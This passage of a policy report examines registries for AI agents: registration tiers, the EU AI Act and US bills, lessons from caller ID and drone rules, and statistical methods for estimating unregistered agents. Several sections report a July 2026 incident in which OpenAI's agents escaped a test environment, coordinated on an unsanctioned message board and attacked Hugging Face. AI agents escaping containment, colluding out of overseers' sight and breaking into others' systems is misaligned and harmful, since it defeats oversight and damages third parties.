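Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so courts and regulators can refer to it. Standard registration adds facts about the agent and gives its deployer legal protection. According to Blycha and colleagues, these facts include the agent's function, the responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy. The main attraction is limited liability, which courts could withdraw, as they can from owners who abuse a company. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and an agreed way of settling disputes. A program on a blockchain would hold the bond.

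Werbach expects the records to help insurers price the risk of agents. The insurance would make registration more attractive, which would produce more records, and this cycle could continue without a government mandate.

Limited liability gives deployers a powerful incentive to register, but it shifts losses to victims. If an agent with a $100,000 bond caused $1 million of damage, the victims could be left $900,000 short unless a court withdrew the protection or the deployer had insurance. Deployers of risky agents would also gain the most from registering, so insurers might end up covering riskier agents than they expected.

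In the abstract, Werbach refers to registering "agents" but doesn't say whether each running copy needs its own entry. The higher tiers would suit long-lived agents better. If a bond cost $1,000, registering all 25 instances in the cloud-computing job would tie up $25,000, and most companies would surely register one agent and let it start the other 24. But insurers might eventually push for a count of running copies, because a company that insured 10,000 deployers of the same model would want to know how many copies could fail on the same day.

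### What the law requires now

The existing law closest to a registration duty is the European Union's AI Act, which sets up a database of high-risk AI systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit. Blycha and colleagues explain that providers must register themselves and each such system before putting it on the market. Providers must also register systems that are on the Act's list of sensitive uses but that they have judged not to be high-risk. Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems must register their use too.

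The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind.

An entry can show that a product is on the market or that its provider has recalled it, but not how many copies are running. Suppose a company registers a system that screens job applications and sells it to 400 employers. Some run one copy and others run 50 during a recruitment drive, but the database still has one entry. The provider files the entry before the first sale and has no duty to update it as copies start and stop. Blycha and colleagues add that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk list, so they wouldn't appear at all.

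Hadfield found no registration scheme specifically for AI in the United States, only the ordinary registration of companies and of products that happen to contain AI, such as medical devices.

Several bills would change this. The most detailed is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. The June 2026 discussion draft, Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require platforms with more than 50 million US customers to admit people's agents on the same terms as the people themselves. The agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could let them self-certify, and platforms could turn away agents from unregistered providers. Warner introduced the bill on July 21, and it then went to the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

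The draft covers self-hosted agents better than most proposals because its definition of "provider" includes someone who runs an agent only for their own use. But the Commission would register providers rather than agents, so a company with ten million agents would have one entry, the same as a hobbyist with one agent. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The providers of these agents would have much less reason to register.

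An attack in July 2026 shows how much a list of providers can leave out. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by the research group METR, reports that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and about 700 carried out the attack. For all these agents, a register of providers would have shown one name, OpenAI. Warner's bill wouldn't have applied to them because it concerns consumers' agents.

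Other American bills cover different parts of the problem:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).
- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make AI web crawlers disclose who they are and why they are visiting a site, as MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026) reports.
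- A bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes a public registry and a registration duty for foreign AI developers.

Delaware is proposing something close to an A-corp. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would manage daily business. Both are promoting the plan. Nay's company leads the partnership developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Each AIC would have a single owner, who would have to give it enough capital but would otherwise be shielded from its debts, except in cases such as fraud. The AIC would have to keep a log and tell the people it dealt with that it was part of a test. A committee would decide which companies could join, none could engage in banking, and the program would end after 30 months.

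This would be a useful trial of whether courts and businesses can deal with a company run by an AI. It wouldn't test mandatory registration, since companies would apply to join. Nothing in the published description requires them to report how many copies they run. The owner can also be another company, so finding a responsible person could take an extra step.

### Lessons from caller ID and drones

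Two older American schemes show what happens after registration becomes compulsory. The first deals with phone calls that display a false number. Since June 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large phone companies to sign calls cryptographically on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. Each signature carries one of three ratings. The highest means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The lowest means only that the company knows where the call entered its network.

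The FCC also keeps a database in which phone companies describe what they do to prevent illegal robocalls. Since September 2021, other phone companies have had to refuse calls directly from any company missing from the database. This rule is very similar to the two-sided duty that Arbel and colleagues propose, and it gives companies a strong reason to file something.

Companies' filings aren't always adequate. In December 2024, more than three years after the refusal rule took effect, the FCC ordered over 2,400 companies to fix deficient filings or explain why they should stay in the database. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 companies. An agent registry with a similar rule would probably fill up quickly, and its operator would need staff to find the bad entries and the power to remove them.

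Agents would be harder to police than phone companies. A call has to pass from one phone company to another, and each knows which company handed it the call. But an agent can reach a website over an ordinary internet connection and look like a person with a browser. The robocall database also lists companies rather than individual calls, so even a perfect version wouldn't show how many calls were in progress.

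Drones seem closer to agents, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to know about individual machines. Registration began in December 2015. It costs $5 and takes a few minutes online. Nearly 300,000 owners signed up in the first 30 days, which suggests that many people will register if it is cheap and easy. Registration also needs a firm legal basis. In May 2017 a federal court struck down the rule for hobbyists, and Congress had to restore it that December.

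The drone register has the same problem with units as many of the plans for agents. Commercial operators register each drone, but a hobbyist gets one number for all of theirs, and hobbyists' drones of 250 grams or less are exempt. The FAA had about 800,000 registrations by 2025, but that total adds commercial drones to hobbyists, so it is not a count of either drones or owners. The FAA has to estimate the hobby fleet separately.

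Remote ID, which the FAA has enforced since March 2024, comes closer to a live count. Most drones that need registration must broadcast an identifier and their position while they fly, so anyone nearby with a receiver can tell which ones are in the air. The broadcasts are useful only if someone receives them, and in 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the state, local and tribal police it interviewed knew little about Remote ID or how to use it.

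A deployer could make its agents send out a signal like the one drones broadcast, and the regular renewals that keep an entry in a registry work in much the same way. But manufacturers can build the transmitter into a drone before selling it, whereas anyone who runs an open model can delete the code that reports to a registry. Police can also see and hear a drone that isn't broadcasting, while an investigator looking for an agent that isn't reporting would need other evidence, such as a website's visit records or a data centre's chip use.

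## Estimating how many agents are missing

Even where registration is compulsory, some agents will go unregistered. A registry that lists 40,000 agents could cover nearly all of them or only a small fraction, and its own records would look the same in both cases. Estimating how many are missing requires outside evidence, such as a payment network's records or a data centre's output.

### Who will be absent

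Six groups of agents are likely to be missing, for different reasons.

| Agents | Why they are absent | Where they may leave a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted agents on downloadable models | No company stands between the user and the model, so registration is up to the user | Cloud rentals, chip purchases, websites they visit |
| Agents working inside a user's own browser session | To the website, they look like the user | Records of the company hosting the model |
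| Agents abroad | The law may not reach their deployer or host | Visits and payments to domestic services |
| Forgotten agents in companies | Whoever started them has left or never told anyone | Bills from model hosts, access codes still in use |
| A developer's internal agents | They serve no customers, and the rules may cover only products | The developer's logs and chip use |
| Copies run by criminals or without anyone's permission | The operator is hiding, or there is no operator | Victims' records |

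Which agents are missing from a registry depends partly on who keeps it. Suppose a sales analyst builds an agent that checks competitors' prices every night, then changes jobs. The agent keeps running and the company keeps paying the model host, but nobody at the company remembers the agent. It will be missing from a registry that relies on deployers to report their own agents, but will probably appear in one kept by model hosts.

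The same is true of many browser agents. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, explains that when an agent operates the user's own browser, a website may receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the user. The website can't list such an agent, but the company serving the agent's model might be able to.

Self-hosted agents are harder to find under either arrangement. Chan and colleagues point out that users can run them on rented hardware as well as their own. If the hardware is rented, the cloud company may have a record of the customer even when no model host has a record of the agent.

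The groups also overlap. An employee might run a downloadable model on a personal laptop, have it work through the browser and then forget about it. Adding separate estimates for the six groups would count that agent three times.

### How capable a missing agent can be

A self-hosted agent's abilities depend on the best model that anyone can download. Such models are often called "open-weight" because their developers publish the parameters, or weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a general index of AI progress with those of the best closed models, which are available only as a service. On December 3, 2026, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

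The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better downloadable model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Several of the major releases since 2024 that Raschka examined were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

For cyberattacks, one of the more worrying uses of an unregistered agent, the gap may be wider. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

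A regulator can therefore expect that in about three to seven months, self-hosted agents will be able to do whatever a registered agent on the best public model can do today. That leaves some time to prepare, but not much. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, although a developer can withdraw one from its own service.

The lag doesn't apply to every missing agent. Many self-hosted agents are further behind, because the largest downloadable models need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. An agent in a browser session can use the best public model. A developer's internal agents may be ahead of anything on sale because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model.

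### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A statistician can do the same with two lists of agents.

Suppose a registry holds 40,000 agents. A payment network independently logs 5,000 agents making purchases, and 3,200 of them are also in the registry. The registry therefore covers 64% of the agents that the network saw. If it covers the same share of all agents, there are 40,000 ÷ 0.64 = 62,500 in total, and 22,500 are missing. In general:

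estimated total = agents on the first list × agents on the second list ÷ agents on both

Only 1,800 of the 22,500 missing agents appear in the network log. The other 20,700 are in neither the log nor the registry, and their number is an estimate based on the assumption that registered and unregistered agents are equally likely to use the network. Of the 40,000 registered agents, 3,200 used it, or 8%. If the 1,800 unregistered agents in the log are also 8% of all unregistered agents, there are 22,500 unregistered agents in total.

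This assumption will often be wrong, because people who keep their agents out of a registry, whether for privacy or for fraud, will probably also avoid a payment network that logs agents. If only 2% of unregistered agents use the network, the same 1,800 agents represent 90,000 missing ones, so the true total is 130,000 and the registry covers 31% of it. The two lists would be the same in either case, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

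Longer lists wouldn't solve this, because even with lists of this size, chance alone would move the estimate of 62,500 by only about 1,250 in either direction. Publishing that margin of error would make the estimate look far more reliable than it is.

Mixing different kinds of agents has the same effect, even if nobody is hiding agents. The table divides the agents in the example into shopping agents, which often register and often buy things, and office agents, which rarely do either.

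| | In the registry | In the payment log | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agents | 10,000 | 3,750 | 3,000 | 12,500 |
| Office agents | 30,000 | 1,250 | 200 | 187,500 |
| Both kinds, calculated together | 40,000 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 62,500 |

Adding the two separate estimates gives 200,000 agents, more than three times the combined figure. The combined figure is too low because most of the agents in the payment log are shopping agents, and the registry covers 80% of those but only 16% of office agents. A statistician should therefore estimate each kind of agent separately wherever the lists show which kind each entry is.

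A third list can help detect some of the remaining bias. Suppose a large website logs 1,000 registered and 500 unregistered agents, and the payment log contains 80 of the registered agents (8%) and 10 of the unregistered ones (2%). This difference shows that unregistered agents tend to avoid the payment network. Using the 2% rate would raise the estimate of missing agents from 22,500 to 90,000. The corrected estimate still misses agents that avoid all three lists, including any that the website and the bank mistake for their users.

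The estimate can also be too high. If a tenth of the 3,200 matches fail because agents gave the payment network a different identifier, the overlap falls to 2,880 and the estimated total rises to about 69,400. Dead entries also raise the estimate, because they make the registry longer but list agents that never buy anything. The total would also be too high if people treated the two lists as alternatives, for example if they saw no reason to register an agent elsewhere once it had joined the network's own scheme.

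Both lists must count the same thing over the same period. A registry lists the travel company's 1,000 booking agents as 3,000 instances, but the bank sees at most 1,000 buyers. Unregistered agents are especially hard to count consistently because they may have no identifier. One that pays with three cards could appear in the log as three agents.

If the lists match well and the main problem is that the same agents avoid both, the result is best read as a minimum. The regulator could say that at least 22,500 agents are probably missing, rather than about 22,500.

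### Checking against computing capacity

Agents missing from every registry still need a model, and the model needs chips, so computing capacity provides a check on the number of agents that doesn't depend on them identifying themselves. Suppose a host can produce ten million tokens a second, and each active agent receives 50 a second. The host can then serve 200,000 agents at once. If each agent is active a fifth of the time and spends the rest waiting for a web page, a program or a person, the host could have a million agents open.

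This calculation divides by an agent's own speed, so it gives a number of agents, while Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers gives an amount of work.

The result depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them makes a large difference.

| Assumption | Agents active at once | Agents open |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Half the output goes to ordinary chats, not agents | 100,000 | 500,000 |
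| Each active agent receives 125 tokens a second | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| The ten million includes tokens that the model reads, nine for each one it writes | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Each agent is active a fiftieth of the time | 200,000 | 10,000,000 |

The row about reading and writing is there because "tokens per second" is ambiguous. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running such models, warns that the term can mean either the tokens a model generates or all the tokens it processes. Agents read much more text than they write, so confusing the two could change the estimate tenfold.

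The example also assumes that the host has enough memory. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) treats speed, memory and the number of simultaneous sequences (roughly, the requests that the model is working on) as separate resources. Long conversations fill the memory that holds their context, so a host fast enough for 200,000 agents might have enough memory for only 60,000 of their conversations at once.

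An auditor can avoid some of these problems by asking for measurements instead of capacities. The host could report how many tokens it generated for agents on a given day and how many sequences were active each minute. The number of active sequences would replace the estimate of 200,000 without any assumption about speed, though it would still leave out agents that were waiting.

The share of time that agents are active is the hardest number to estimate, because a waiting agent uses almost no computing power. Chips limit how many agents can work at once, but not how many can exist. The check is therefore more useful for judging how much agents could do at once than for finding forgotten agents that run for a minute a day.

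A host that could support a million open agents but has registered 300,000 has not necessarily left out 700,000, because it may have spare chips or serve mostly chats. The comparison is more informative when the host's measured output for agents is too large for the agents it has registered. For example, if a host produces ten million tokens a second for agents and says its 300,000 registered agents are active a fifth of the time, each would have to receive about 167 tokens a second while active. If the host's agents normally receive 50, then it has left some out or they are active much more often than it says. An auditor could detect an error of this size, but not one of 10%.

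This works for a host that the auditor can inspect. But according to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading AI companies. Epoch AI thinks smaller language-model companies and people running downloadable models probably use part of it. Some of the rest goes to video, robotics, biology and recommendation systems. Know-your-customer rules could show who rents these chips, but not whether the renters are running agents. Epoch AI has also estimated how many tokens a second all the world's chips could produce. Dividing such an estimate by an agent's speed in tokens a second would give an upper limit on the number of agents working at once worldwide, but not how many were in any particular country.

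### Evidence on coverage

There is little direct evidence on coverage, partly because no general registry of running agents exists. For now, researchers can measure only the number of agents that companies don't know about and the number that don't declare themselves.

Many of the questions a company survey might ask about forgotten agents would not give a coverage rate. Suppose 80% of companies say they have discovered at least one unknown agent. That 80% would include both a company that had listed 999 of its 1,000 agents and a company that had listed only one of its ten. A useful survey would ask each company how many agents it had on its list and how many more it found when it searched, then total both counts across all companies.

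It also matters who paid for such a survey. A security company that sells tools for finding unknown agents benefits from a high figure, and it may survey its own customers, who are more likely than most to have a problem. Even an independent survey would miss the agents that companies still haven't found. A company could estimate those by comparing two lists. If its register has 400 agents, and its bills and network records show 250, of which 150 are also in the register, then the register covers about 60% of the agents. The company probably has around 670 in total.

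Traffic figures can mislead in a different way. Loosemore reports that visits to US shops from links in generative AI services grew by 4,700% in the year to July 2025, from a tiny base. Most of these visitors were people who had used a chatbot for research and then clicked a link, and the figure leaves out any agent that opened a shop's page in its user's browser without following such a link. Loosemore also reports that objections to property-tax valuations in a Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. The rise shows how AI can add to an office's workload, but not that agents were filing the objections on their own.

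Measuring undeclared traffic requires some way to recognise it. Software that looks for unusual behaviour can catch an agent that fills in a form in half a second, but it will miss one that works at a human pace. The share of traffic it flags is therefore a minimum. Loosemore concludes that organisations shouldn't count on being able to tell whether they are dealing with a person or an agent.

A shop might find it easier to ask its customers. It could email a random sample of 1,000 buyers, promise not to cancel anything, and ask whether they or their software had placed the order. If 120 said it was software and only 30 of those orders had come with an agent ID, about a quarter of the shop's agent orders would be identified. Most people who let an agent buy their groceries have no reason to lie about it, though people with something to hide wouldn't answer truthfully.

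A developer's internal agents would appear in neither kind of study, and even OpenAI had difficulty noticing its own agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said the company didn't know which model powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after a security alert the day before, although one of its teams had seen early signs of agents misbehaving in late May.

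OpenAI had started these agents itself, so it could in principle have listed them all, but it had not connected the agents it was running to what they were doing elsewhere. An accurate count of internal agents is therefore weak evidence that a developer has them under control. A registry that covered internal agents might still have shortened the search, because investigators could have seen which developers were running large numbers of agents that week and asked each of them to check its logs.

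### Does a registry count only the harmless?

The most obvious objection to a registry is that criminals won't register their agents. A regulator would have detailed records of calendar assistants and price collectors, but none of agents that steal passwords. The two-list method wouldn't help much, because criminals are the most likely to avoid both lists.

The objection is right that a registry can't count malicious agents, but registered agents can also cause harm. A law-abiding company's agent can have a fault, be manipulated by a hostile web page or do something its developer never intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company that would presumably obey a registration law. Several reasons for counting agents, such as limiting their combined payments and judging how many would fail together, mainly concern ordinary agents.

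Supporters of registries reply that registration narrows the search. If the harmless agents are all on a list, investigators can concentrate on the rest. How much this helps depends on coverage. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 agents are harmful and none of those register:

| Share of harmless agents registered | Unregistered agents | Share of unregistered agents that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 36,640 | 2.7% |
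| 90% | 10,900 | 9.2% |
| 99% | 1,990 | 50% |

An investigator who treated every unregistered agent as a suspect would be wrong about 97% of the time at 64% coverage, and half the time at 99% coverage. A registry with moderate coverage therefore does little to identify bad agents, and treating absence from it as evidence of guilt would be unfair. At any level of coverage, the investigator must also find the unregistered agents, because a registry shows only which agents can be ruled out.

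Services can also restrict unregistered agents, for instance by slowing down their payments, as Chan and colleagues suggest. This doesn't work on an agent logged in as its user.

Loosemore's better answer to this problem is to limit the action instead of trying to detect the agent. A bank could let any session without an agent ID pay out up to $200 a day and ask the account holder to confirm anything larger on a separate device. A registered agent's principal could set a higher limit in advance. Most people would rarely notice the rule, and an undeclared agent could do only limited damage whether or not the bank recognised it. Loosemore also recommends giving the customer a receipt and a way to undo the action, which would help when an agent stays within the limit but buys the wrong thing.

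These limits also have weaknesses. An agent that can read its user's messages may be able to answer the request for confirmation. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts could still move $200,000 a day, so the bank has to check who opens accounts, as it already must. Limits on customers also don't apply to an agent that breaks into a server instead of asking for service.

The reply is convincing for banks, shops and public offices, which can give registered agents more freedom and apply default limits to the rest. Those limits would work even if the registry covered only a tenth of all agents. But narrowing a search requires nearly complete coverage, which a registry is unlikely to achieve while people can run capable models on their own machines.
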